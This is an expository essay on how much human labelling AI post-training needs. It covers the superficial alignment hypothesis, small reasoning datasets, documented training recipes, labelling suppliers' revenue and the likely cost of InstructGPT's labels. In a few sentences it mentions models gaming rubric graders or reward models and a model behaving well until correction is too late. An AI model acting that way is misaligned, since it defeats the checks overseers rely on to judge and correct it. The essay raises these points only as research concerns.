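A model is $(b, \delta)$-adaptable to a task if $C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \leq b$. For example, if a million-bit program gets a model to 75% on grade-school mathematics, the model is (1,000,000, 75%)-adaptable to it. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that pretrained models are adaptable to many useful tasks with a small $b$ and a high $\delta$, even though those tasks would need a very long program without the model.

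The group saw no principled way to choose how short the program had to be or how high the score, so they plotted score against program length and left the threshold to the reader. This doesn't settle what Zhou and colleagues meant by "sufficiently", but it lets the two sides argue about a specific length and score.

### Programs built from data, weights and prompts

No procedure can find the shortest program for every task. But any program that works gives an upper limit on the task's complexity, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and kept the shortest they found at each score. They counted the Python script and any data or weights it loaded, but not the standard software libraries it called.

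Some of the programs contain training data. The script tunes the model on a set of examples and then uses the tuned model to answer the test questions. To save space, the model itself compresses the examples, using a method called arithmetic coding. A text $x_0 \cdots x_{n-1}$ then takes about

$$-\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \log_2 \rho(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1})$$

bits, where $\rho$ is the probability that the model gives each token. A token that the model expected with a probability of 50% costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 costs ten. A token that it was 99% sure of costs almost nothing. Text that a model already predicts well is therefore cheap, which is interesting because Harada and colleagues found that such text also improved their models most.

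The script compresses each batch of examples just before training on it, so the data takes fewer bits to encode as the model learns. The full mathematics set has 395,000 problems and took about 30 million bits, or 76 bits per problem, slightly less than the 80 bits that ten typed characters normally take. The group also tried subsets of 8 to 32,768 examples.

Other programs contain an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a frozen model behaves. For a layer with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, an adapter of rank $r$ that stores each weight in 16 bits takes

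$$16\,r\,(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$$

bits. With 4,000 inputs and outputs and a rank of one, that is 128,000 bits for a layer that has 16 million weights of its own. One version of the method also learned how many weights to keep and how precisely to store them.

The last kind of program contains a prompt, compressed like the training data. Some prompts held only examples, while others followed URIAL and added an explanation of the task. Prompts mostly gave the best scores among the shortest programs, training data among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest.

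### From half a kilobyte to six gigabytes

The models were SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and two sizes of Olmo 3. Most of the experiments used versions from the end of the first pretraining stage, before their developers added instruction data. The tasks were grade-school mathematics, English-to-French translation and IFEval's checkable instructions, such as "do not use commas". The translation score, BLEU, measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

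| Task | Pretrained model | Score reached | Program length in bits | The same in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Olmo 3 32B | 72.2% | 4,358 | 545 bytes |
| Mathematics | Olmo 3 32B | 78.4% | 1.2 million | 151 kilobytes |
| Mathematics | Olmo 3 7B | 67.6% (its best) | 5 million | 625 kilobytes |
| Mathematics | SmolLM3 | 58.4% (its best) | 50 billion | 6.2 gigabytes |
| Translation | Olmo 3 7B | 34.4 BLEU | 3,992 | 499 bytes |
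| Checkable instructions | Olmo 3 7B | 68.5% (its best) | 25 million | 3.1 megabytes |

Before any adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems, and Olmo 3 7B scored 22.6 BLEU in translation. Half a kilobyte was therefore enough for most of the improvement on two different tasks. The prompt itself may have been much shorter. The prompting script alone took 3,704 bits, so if the 4,358-bit program used that script, as the shortest programs usually did, its compressed prompt took only 654 bits.

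The same table also gives the critics some support. Raising the mathematics score from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program about 275 times as long, and even the longest programs the group tried did not get Olmo 3 32B much further. On the smaller models, programs of 100,000 bits still fell well short of the best scores in mathematics and instruction following. Raghavendra and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they counted examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no conflict with the hypothesis, because their definition allows a task to need much more information when the target score is higher.

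SmolLM3's 6.2 gigabytes is probably an overestimate, though it looks like the strongest evidence for the critics. Three billion parameters at 16 bits each come to about 6 gigabytes, so this program seems to be a complete copy of the retrained model. The group had retrained it on the mathematics set, which is only about 30 million bits. A program that contained that set and repeated the same training would, in principle, produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long. The group's data programs did not match the score, perhaps because they used higher learning rates. The true complexity at 58.4% could easily be a few megabytes.

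To see what pretraining contributes, the group also adapted models with random weights. A random Olmo 3 7B scored at most 1.1% in mathematics, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. It reached 26.6% on checkable instructions, presumably because even nonsense text can satisfy some of them, such as an instruction to avoid commas. The comparison matters because the group could not estimate $C(T_\delta)$, the task's complexity without any model. They could therefore calculate how little information someone has to add to a pretrained model, but not how much the model already holds about the task.

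The experiments also tested Chen and colleagues' method of isolating superficial knowledge, which changes only a model's last layer. On Olmo 3 7B, it gave longer programs and lower accuracy than the alternatives. A short program can also change other layers, so the shares Chen and colleagues reported may understate how much of a chat model's improvement a short program could produce.

Post-training made the necessary programs much shorter. For the post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made almost no difference to the score. SmolLM3's best mathematics score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. One reason is that both developers included training data for these two tests in post-training. SmolLM3's post-training data contained 37.5 billion distinct tokens, or about 150 gigabytes. A short program is enough because the weights,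 which don't count toward its length, already contain the results of that training.

### Few bits can still take many labels

The length of the final program does not measure the work of finding it, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge. For the mathematics adapters, they trained on all 395,000 problems but counted only the adapter's weights and the script. For the checkable instructions, they had a post-trained version of Olmo 3 32B write ten answers to each of about 15,000 prompts, then kept 37,000 distinct, correct answers. An adapter trained on those answers can be small, but training it still required the prompts, the checking program and a model that could already do the task.

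The number of bits needed to record a choice doesn't measure the work needed to make it. When Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates as a fourth example in a prompt, recording which one won would have taken less than seven bits, since $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$, but finding it took 100 evaluations. If people had graded the responses, that would have taken a lot of human work.

InstructGPT's rankings illustrate the same point with real human labels. A ranking of nine outputs is one of $9! = 362{,}880$ possible orders, so it takes 18.5 bits to record, leaving ties aside. Even if all 33,207 training rankings had covered nine outputs, they would fit in 77 kilobytes. That is about half the length of the program that took Olmo 3 32B to 78.4% in mathematics, yet it records much of the work of a team of about 40 people. A few bits can take a lot of work to produce, as when a clinical trial follows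 thousands of patients for years to get the single bit of whether a drug works.

Conversely, a large dataset can require little human work. GPT-3 wrote most of the 52,000 instructions in *Self-Instruct* from 175 human-written tasks. The number of bits measures how much information a model lacks for a task, given the right program, but not how many people have to write or judge before anyone knows what that program is.

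### A thousand examples of reasoning

In early 2025, two groups applied LIMA's idea to difficult mathematics, where critics had the best evidence that small datasets were not enough. Both groups wanted to build a reasoning model, which writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. OpenAI and DeepSeek had built such models with large-scale reinforcement learning.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics competitions, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and a solution for each. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that the model they planned to tune, or a smaller one from the same family, could already solve. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining questions across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces.

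In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of problems and kept those that a small mathematics model failed four times in a row and a stronger model solved in only one to three of 32 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 and two other reasoning models wrote solutions to the remaining 2,125, and the researchers chose the 800 problems whose solutions scored best on a set of rules. A list of the chosen problems would fit in two kilobytes, but models had to make a huge number of attempts to find them.

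Both groups tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which they called their base model, although its developer, Alibaba, had already trained it as an assistant. Their experiments therefore start later in training than LIMA's did and rely on the human labels used to make that assistant.

| | s1 | LIMO |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 1,000 | 800 |
| Author of the solutions | Gemini Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 and two other models |
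| AIME 2024, before tuning | 26.7% | 16.5% |
| AIME 2024, after tuning | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| MATH500, before tuning | 84.0% | 79.4% |
| MATH500, after tuning | 92.6% | 95.6% |

AIME is an American competition for strong high-school students, and MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems of varying difficulty. The AIME figures should be interpreted cautiously because the 2024 test has only 30 questions, so *s1*'s improvement means 15 correct answers instead of 8. The two papers also report starting scores ten points apart for the same model, which suggests that the testing method affects scores considerably.

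Budget forcing raised the s1 model's score on AIME to 56.7% without any new training data. Whenever the model would otherwise stop reasoning, the software blocks the marker that ends the reasoning and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", then reread the word after the "Wait" and corrected its answer to three. Forcing it to continue six times brought no further improvement, and doing so too often could send it into a loop.

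### What the reasoning examples taught

Muennighoff and colleagues believe that the model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in pretraining and that their examples only activated its ability to reason. They compare this to the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their most striking evidence is that an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the training solutions correct. A model can hardly learn correct mathematics from answers that are wrong nearly half the time, but it can learn to reason at length and check its work.

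LIMO's selection rules also favored a particular writing style. Length counted for 30% of a solution's score, and the rest depended on how often the solution used words such as "check" and "verify", "perhaps" and "might", or "therefore" and "since". Style and competence are hard to separate here too, because a model that writes "let me check" may then check its work.

Ye and colleagues also held the tuning data fixed and varied the pretraining, which Zhou and colleagues had not done. They tuned an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same examples. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH500, while the newer model scored 57.1% and 94.8%. The two models also differ in post-training, but a gap this large is good evidence that how well the examples work depends on what the model already knows.

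These results come from the first version of the dataset, which had 817 examples. According to GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), the project's code page, the model trained on that version scored 44.6% on AIME 2025. Students took that test after Alibaba had released the starting model, so the questions could not have been in the pretraining data. The score may be lower than the 57.1% on the older test because the newer test was harder or because the model had seen some of the older questions. A score of 44.6% still suggests that most of the model's ability did not come from having seen the questions before.

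The evidence that more examples would not have helped is weaker. Ye and colleagues trained the same model on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, and its AIME score fell to 6.5%. Those solutions were in a more conventional step-by-step format, so the comparison changes both the kind of solution and the number of examples. Muennighoff and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training on all 59,000 of their examples. That model scored 53.3% on AIME and about the same as s1 on the other tests. But the AIME test had only 30 questions, and their 95% interval for the difference in scores ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

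### Later attempts to repeat the result

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran the most useful independent test, in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*. They sorted the AIME 2024 questions into four difficulty levels and tuned the same Qwen model on between 50 and 20,000 correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

| Level | Before tuning | After about 1,000 examples | With far more examples |
|---|---|---|---|
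| Easy | Above 50% | Not the focus of the study | Not the focus of the study |
| Medium | About 10% | About 90% | Little left to gain |
| Hard | Not reported separately | About 25% | Levels off at about 65% |
| Extremely hard | Models fail almost uniformly | Models fail almost uniformly | Models fail almost uniformly |

The thousand-example result held for the medium questions, though it took at least 500 solutions. The branch of mathematics they came from hardly mattered. On hard questions, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples, and only models that used reinforcement learning or outside tools got past 65%. Sun and colleagues concluded that a larger dataset helps, contrary to the claims in *s1* and *LIMO*.

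They traced the failures on hard questions to the number of steps. When given the four steps of one geometry problem separately, the LIMO model got them right in 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of its attempts. Multiplying these gives a 19% chance of solving the whole problem, and the model solved it in one attempt out of eight. Given several attempts per question, the models tuned on small datasets could solve about as many questions as DeepSeek-R1, but much less reliably. That fits the idea that the models already had the ability and that more training makes it reliable.

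This study has two weaknesses. First, the researchers assigned the levels according to which models, including the s1 and LIMO models, solved which questions. Since "medium" partly means "solvable after small-scale tuning", the jump at that level is less surprising than it looks. Second, they trained for five passes at every size, so 1,000 examples gave about 156 updates and 20,000 gave 3,125. As in the power-law experiments, some of the benefit of more examples may come from longer training.

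The benefit of careful selection held up less well. Sun and colleagues found a difference of only about one percentage point between training on randomly chosen examples and training on a set built to resemble the test. Yet a model trained on 1,000 random examples from the *s1* collection had scored only 36.7% on AIME, compared with 50.0% for one trained on the selected examples. One possible explanation is that selection matters more when the solutions are worse. Sun and colleagues found that training on Gemini's solutions gave worse results than training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the same questions.

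*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes s1.1, an updated version of *s1* that replaces Gemini's traces with DeepSeek-R1's and comes in several sizes. The grader judged 63.0% of the new solutions correct.

Smaller models benefited much less. *Through the Valley* (2025) pointed out that the thousand-example results came mostly from models with about 32 billion parameters. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), small models tuned on the s1 examples often got stuck repeating themselves, and DeepSeek-R1's longer traces made this worse. Repetition accounted for more than 60% of the wrong answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on those traces.

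*Input-Time Scaling* (2025) compared LIMO's examples with lower-quality ones on small models. One model scored 58.8% on ordinary competition problems when trained on LIMO's examples and 44.2% when trained on the others, but it averaged only 3.3% on the 2024 and 2025 AIME tests with either set. The advantage of the better data also shrank as the models became more capable. These results are consistent with Zhou and colleagues' condition for LIMA, that the pretrained model has to be strong. Sun and colleagues add that Qwen models already tend to check their work and backtrack, which Llama models do not, so a result on Qwen may not carry over to every strong model.

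Researchers were still using these datasets in 2026, though often without retesting the original claim. *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (2026) kept the LIMO and s1.1 questions but used four models to write new solutions, two of which had already written solutions for LIMO. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats the conclusion that reasoning is "latent in pretrained weights", but it presents s1 as its own model, so it isn't independent confirmation.

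### If people had written the solutions

A thousand reasoning examples would take people a long time to write. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an average length of about 5,000 tokens for the s1 examples and 10,000 for s1.1. The s1 set therefore contains about 5 million tokens, more than seven times as many as LIMA's responses. At the 500 words an hour used earlier for LIMA, typing it out would take about 7,600 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work. The s1.1 set would take twice as long. Both estimates assume that the writers already know how to solve the problems.

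Asking for shorter solutions might not help, since Sun and colleagues got worse results with the shortest traces. The 182 probability questions in the *s1* collection came from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams with handwritten answers, but Muennighoff and colleagues had Gemini write new traces for those questions too.

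## What laboratories still pay people to write and judge

Published recipes suggest that several developers stopped commissioning ordinary demonstrations, or bought very few, as one would expect if a thousand examples were enough to make a good assistant. But one supplier of expert work took in more money in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, nearly all of it from companies that build large models.

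### Meta's 27,540 demonstrations

Meta released its Llama 2 models in July 2023, two months after the LIMA paper. According to the technical report, *Llama 2* (2023), the developers started with public instruction-tuning data but found much of it too uniform or too low in quality for conversation. They set aside millions of those examples and hired vendors, whose annotators wrote both prompts and responses. The smaller set gave notably better results, a finding the developers compared to LIMA's. But they collected 27,540 demonstrations, far more than LIMA's thousand and about twice as many as InstructGPT's labellers had written.

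Meta stopped paying people to write more responses after checking 180 examples by hand and finding that the tuned model's responses were often as good as the human-written ones. More human-written responses would have added little, so Meta put more of its annotation effort into having people compare responses.

Meta commissioned 1,418,091 comparisons, more than 50 for every demonstration. Zhao and colleagues' figure of about 3 million includes public collections, one of which supplied over a million comparisons from Stack Exchange. Each of Meta's annotators typed a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the model, chose one and marked how much better it was. They judged one pair at a time, while InstructGPT's pairs came from rankings and overlapped heavily. Counting only separate judgements, Meta's annotators made between 5 and 14 times as many as InstructGPT's.

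Comparisons also go out of date, because the reward model becomes less reliable as the chat model's responses change. Meta therefore bought comparisons in weekly batches, using the latest versions of the chat model. Demonstrations stay useful for longer, at least until the model can write better ones.

The accuracy of Meta's reward model was still rising with the amount of training data when Meta published, which the developers took as a sign that more annotations would help. On Meta's own test pairs, the helpfulness model agreed with the annotator 63.2% of the time. Agreement was 80.7% when the annotator had called one response significantly better and 54.7% when the difference was negligible, and more data can't do much about pairs that people can barely tell apart. This trend also covers only the reward model's accuracy, and Meta assumed that improvements there would carry over to the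 chat model.

Meta largely agreed with LIMA that a small number of good demonstrations is enough, but it also bought 1.4 million human judgments about which of two responses was better. LIMA had used no such data. In a human evaluation on about 4,000 prompts, none of which involved code or reasoning, the largest Llama 2-Chat model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%.

### Recipes with few human labels

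A year later NVIDIA used far fewer human-annotated examples, about 20,000 according to *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). Half were demonstrations and half were ratings of responses on scales such as helpfulness and correctness. Models generated more than 98% of the data for instruction tuning and preference training. NVIDIA has some financial interest in this method because it sells the chips used to generate the data.

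NVIDIA trained a reward model on those 10,000 ratings and used it to judge the model-written responses. On pairs of responses that are hard to tell apart, the reward model picked the better one 87% of the time, compared with 54% for a language model that NVIDIA simply asked to choose. Guessing would give 50%. The two models may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a modest number of human ratings can improve a large number of machine judgements.

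The figure of 20,000 may be too low. NVIDIA also trained on public datasets that contain human work, and it is unclear whether the count includes them. One of these datasets, PRM800K, consists of human judgements on individual steps of mathematical solutions.

*Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, lists its 939,344 instruction-tuning examples by source. Its developers wrote responses by hand for 24 prompts, most likely those about the model itself that needed a fixed answer. They took another 9,500 examples from a dataset written by paid experts and 7,132 from one written by volunteers. Together these make up less than 2% of the total, but the real human share is higher because the list also includes large collections such as FLAN, whose answers come partly from older research datasets. Models judged which response was better in each preference pair.

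The Tülu developers also trained on increasing portions of their data. The average score kept rising up to the full set, although accuracy on TruthfulQA fell. This is evidence against a thousand examples being enough for a good all-round model. But the extra examples did not have to come from people. For one dataset, the developers wrote 33 instructions with checkable requirements, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, and GPT-4o turned them into 29,980 examples. Without this dataset and others made by the same method, the model's score on IFEval dropped from 72.8% to 53.6%. The drop overstates the general benefit, since the 33 instructions covered the same 25 types of requirement that IFEval tests.

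The Chinese company DeepSeek went further and trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, without demonstrations. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave a base model problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded it when it got them right. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

DeepSeek paid annotators to rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model used their versions as examples for rewriting others, and people then checked the results. Training on thousands of these examples raised the IFEval score from 46.6% to 71.7% but lowered accuracy on AIME to 59.0%, which the researchers blamed on the small size of the set. Further reinforcement learning and about 800,000 more examples, mostly model-written, brought AIME back up to 79.8%. In his textbook, Lambert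 puts the first set at more than 100,000 examples, but DeepSeek reports "thousands". The rewriting was for users' benefit, and the researchers called its motivation "primarily product-driven".

Olmo 3's developers built preference pairs for its reasoning version without a human or machine judge. *Olmo 3* explains that they collected responses from two Qwen models, with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, and always marked the larger model's response as better. By then, further training Olmo to imitate the larger model's responses made it worse, but training it to prefer them over the smaller model's responses still helped. On the 7-billion-parameter version, accuracy on a coding benchmark rose from 67.8% to 75.1%. The developers made a separate preference set for the non-reasoning version, partly with model judges. *GAW-PO* (2026) used about 209,000 pairs from that set and described them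 as 80% of the whole, which implies a total of about 260,000.

| Model | Human-written demonstrations | Human comparisons or ratings | Model-written or model-judged examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat (2023) | 27,540 | 1,418,091 | Responses sampled during RLHF |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | About 10,000 | About 10,000 | More than 98% of the tuning data, in sets of 160,000 to 800,000 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | At least 16,656, nearly all reused | None reported | Most of 939,344 demonstrations; 354,192 preference pairs |
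| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Some, number undisclosed | Undisclosed | Most of 804,745 demonstrations; 66,000 preference pairs |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | None reported | None reported | About 2.27 million demonstrations; 200,000 preference pairs |
| Closed models in Chatbot Arena's top 50 (November 2024) | Data unreleased | Data unreleased | Data unreleased |

The last row comes from *Tulu 3*, which found that none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, open or closed, had released its post-training data. The well-documented recipes are therefore a poor sample of the industry. Developers who publish their data often have smaller budgets, and most of these teams could generate responses with a strong model that another company had already tuned. The recipes date from 2023 to 2025, and later ones may use more or fewer human labels.

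Like Olmo 3, some newer models are trained on instruction data before post-training. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists instruction-style data from NVIDIA among its pretraining sources. The mathematical part, repeated five times, made up 4.1% of the text, and one of the general parts, repeated six times, made up 1.5%.

### What the suppliers earn

The companies that sell human work to AI developers are private, and the available reports don't describe any of their revenue figures as audited. Some of the figures come from the companies themselves, and others come from leaks or unnamed sources.

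| Supplier | Revenue | Period | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | More than $1 billion | 2024 | Unnamed sources |
| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 | Reported by the company |
| Mercor | More than $450 million a year | Rate in September 2025 | Press report |
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 | Leaked financial document |
| Mercor | $2 billion a year | Rate in June 2026 | Same press report |

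The 2024 figures come from Vinn and Hu (2025) at Reuters, who reported that Surge had grown larger than Scale without outside investment and had Google and OpenAI as clients. The most detailed figures are for Mercor, a former recruitment company that now hires professionals to train and evaluate models. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*, summarised The Information's report that about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from foundation-model companies and that it paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors.

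Mercor's rate of $2 billion a year is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and the company had not actually earned that much. Its growth also overstates the growth of the market, because some of it probably came from customers who left Scale. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, along with other senior staff. Customers reportedly stopped working with Scale that month (SiliconANGLE, 2025), presumably because they didn't want a competitor to see what they were buying. The price is weak evidence of demand for labels, since Meta was also buying people and a share of a company.

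Even so, the contractors do a lot of work. Two thirds of $614 million is about $410 million in six months. Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), which relays a Business Insider story, reports that the contractors earn up to $100 an hour. If that was the maximum, $410 million paid for at least 4.1 million hours, or about 4,000 people working full-time for those six months. Writing all of LIMA's responses would take about 1,000 hours at the speed assumed earlier.

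### Experts, rubrics and environments

Developers hire contractors, including doctors, lawyers, financiers and programmers, for their expertise in areas such as legal reasoning, medical analysis and complex code. Much of the work is judging answers in the contractors' own fields.

An expert can also write a rubric, which is a list of criteria that another person or a model uses to grade responses. Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and $c_i(y)$ is 1 if response $y$ meets it and 0 otherwise. A simple score is

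$$s(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, c_i(y)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a doctor writes a rubric for a question about taking two drugs together. Naming the dangerous interaction is worth 5 points, telling the patient to call the prescriber is worth 3, and listing the symptoms that need urgent care is worth 2. A response that names the interaction and the symptoms but omits the call scores 7 out of 10. The doctor writes the rubric once, and a grader model can then apply it to every response from the model in training. In its first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled 16 responses at a time to each question, so one rubric could replace many individual judgements. The rubric works only as well as the grader applies it, and the model in training may learn to satisfy the criteria without giving good advice.

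In July 2026, Mercor announced it was buying Deeptune, which designs environments for reinforcement learning. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an accounting program, in which a model attempts a task and receives a reward if it succeeds. Some researchers think environments could replace human feedback in certain areas, according to 茄子. But people still have to choose realistic tasks and decide what counts as success.

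DeepSeek's programming problems show how much human work an automatic check can require. The researchers collected 5,151 problems from the competition site Codeforces and 2,504 from another, AtCoder. The official tests were not public, so they had a model write programs that generated test cases. They then removed any test that a correct human submission failed and kept the tests that caught errors in incorrect submissions. The final reward was automatic, but it relied on problems people wrote and on many programmers' attempts to solve them.

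Rubrics and environments are neither demonstrations nor comparisons, so the usual counts of human labels omit them. A developer could report that it used no human comparisons and still have paid thousands of experts to write criteria and tasks. Mercor's revenue doesn't show how common this is, because the reported total combines all these products and also includes evaluation. Even a developer that needed no human input for training would want a lawyer to check whether its model gave sound legal advice.

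### Scarce input or cheap improvement

The spending may mean that human input still limits progress, or that it costs so little compared with computing that a rich developer will buy it even for a small gain. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, favours the first explanation. When the company raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation in November 2026, Foody wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models grow more capable. He has an interest in investors believing this. According to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), Mercor itself spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries, though that figure probably leaves out contractors' pay.

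Large sales are consistent with both readings. Suppose a developer divides its budget between human input $L$, at price $p_L$, and computing $C$, at price $p_C$, and wants the highest quality $Q(L, C)$. It has found the best split when another dollar would bring the same improvement either way:

$$\frac{1}{p_L}\frac{\partial Q}{\partial L} = \frac{1}{p_C}\frac{\partial Q}{\partial C}$$

If developers buy sensibly, their last batch of human data was worth about as much as the computing they could have bought instead. In that case, human input beyond a thousand examples isn't useless. But this doesn't show that human input is the only thing limiting the models, because that would also require more computing to be useless.

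The share of the budget spent on human input is more informative than the total. In a simple model where quality is proportional to $L^a C^b$, with $L$ as human input and $C$ as computing, the best share to spend on human input is $a/(a+b)$, whatever the prices. A best share of 5% would mean that 1% more human input improves quality only about a nineteenth as much as 1% more computing. Suppliers' revenue isn't enough to calculate the share, because it leaves out what their customers spend on computing and on annotators they hire directly.

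The recipes with few human labels support the second reading. On 136 prompts, trained annotators preferred Nemotron-4 340B to a version of GPT-4 in 28.2% of comparisons and preferred GPT-4 in 25.2%. The largest Tülu 3 model averaged 80.7 on its developers' tests, compared with 79.0 for Meta's tuned version of the same base model and 81.6 for GPT-4o. If a developer can get this close with mostly model-written data, the human input that the leading laboratories buy may bring only a small advantage.

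However, Tülu 3 was trained partly on GPT-4o's responses, and a company building the strongest model has no stronger one to copy. This may be one reason foundation-model companies provide so much of Mercor's revenue. Still, an assistant can surpass the model that wrote its training data. NVIDIA tuned an early version of Nemotron on a weaker model's data and got a better assistant than that model, and it credited the stronger base model for the improvement.

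The best documented support for the first reading comes from DeepSeek, although its researchers concluded that reasoning depends more on hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing than on large-scale human annotation. They made an exception for tasks such as writing, where they had no dependable way to score responses automatically. For these, they used human annotation to create examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. Their reward model had learned from 66,000 pairs judged by another model, and the model being trained could find ways to score well without improving if training ran longer. More computing would have made this worse. They did not test whether more human comparisons would have solved the problem, but they expected the lack of reliable feedback to slow progress.

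The professions Mercor hires from partly fit this division. A program can't easily check medical advice or a legal argument, so human judgement is hard to replace there. But Mercor also hires programmers, even though software is one of the easier things to test automatically, and part of their work may be writing the tests.

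## Were human labels ever the binding constraint?

The human labels behind InstructGPT probably cost between $30,000 and $530,000, by the estimate below. Even the higher figure is less than Mercor now pays its contractors in a day. Yet between 2016 and 2018, safety researchers always assumed in their plans that human feedback would be scarce. People now disagree about whether those plans were mistaken.

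### What the planners and others say now

One view is that the plans overestimated the need for labels because nobody foresaw how much a model would learn in pretraining. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) come close to this view in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They found that models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones, and they attributed this to what the models already knew. They concluded that scalable oversight may be easier than people had thought. LIMA's plateau, where 16 times as many examples of the same kind brought no improvement, also suggests that the need for labels was overestimated.

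Jan Leike, first author of the 2018 agenda, has also revised his view of the technology. He wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that there was a lot more uncertainty in 2022, when he first explained his optimism about alignment. Since then, pretraining has kept improving and reinforcement learning has become much more important. He did not say that the earlier plans had called for too many labels.

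*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) describes the same years, but in this account the planners were the optimists. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical, and so did many people working on alignment. He built the system that learned Atari games and backflips partly to show that it could be done. He first planned to use simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing. On this view, the plans were right about the agents of their time, and the reward model made it practical to train them on human evaluations. Christiano adds that a lot of older alignment research is only necessary if RLHF needs more judgements than anyone can supply.

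Others reply that the number of labels was never the main worry. Christiano himself has held since 2015 that having people evaluate a model's actions has two deeper problems: the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate, and a model might behave well until it is too late to correct it. Leike said in his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers can pay people to judge today's tasks, but "eventually that won't be true anymore". His examples included judging whether an agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions. If these are the main worries, a chatbot learning to write good emails from a thousand examples is not evidence against them.

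These views conflict less than they seem to, and Christiano holds two of them. We can check at least the claims about cost with some arithmetic.

### What InstructGPT's labels probably cost

Ouyang and colleagues did not publish the labellers' pay or hours, so any estimate needs assumptions. The demonstrations can't have taken very long to type, since they averaged roughly 30 words (38 tokens) for prompts that labellers wrote and roughly 65 words (88 tokens) for prompts from customers.

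Ranking was more work. The labeller rated each of the four to nine outputs from 1 to 7, answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it (whether it gave harmful advice, for example), and then ranked them all. A screenshot of the labelling interface shows a timer at 5 minutes and 39 seconds on page 3 of 11. At that pace the whole item would take about 20 minutes, but the screenshot contains placeholder text instead of a real article, so it may not reflect normal work.

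| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per demonstration | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Minutes per ranked prompt | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Pay per hour | $10 | $20 | $40 |
| Hours for 12,725 demonstrations | 424 | 1,060 | 2,121 |
| Hours for 33,207 ranked prompts | 2,767 | 5,535 | 11,069 |
| Total hours | 3,191 | 6,595 | 13,190 |
| Total pay | $32,000 | $132,000 | $528,000 |

The middle estimate for the training data alone is about four weeks of full-time work for a team of 40. The validation sets would add almost half as much again, and recruitment, agency fees and the final evaluations would add more.

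Suppose a processor sustains 100 trillion operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A petaflop/s-day then costs $480. At that rate, pretraining GPT-3 costs about $1.75 million, tuning it on the demonstrations about $2,400, and the reinforcement learning about $29,000. The labels therefore cost around four times as much as the training runs that used them, but less than a tenth as much as pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues gave no price, but similarly concluded that data collection and training together cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent to train GPT-3.

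A company that could pay for GPT-3 could presumably have paid for several times as many labels, but cost still had some effect. Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons "for cost reasons", although several opinions would have shown where people disagreed. They kept the team small because close communication is easier with a few people working full-time, and a larger budget would not have removed that limit.

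### Scoring every attempt by hand

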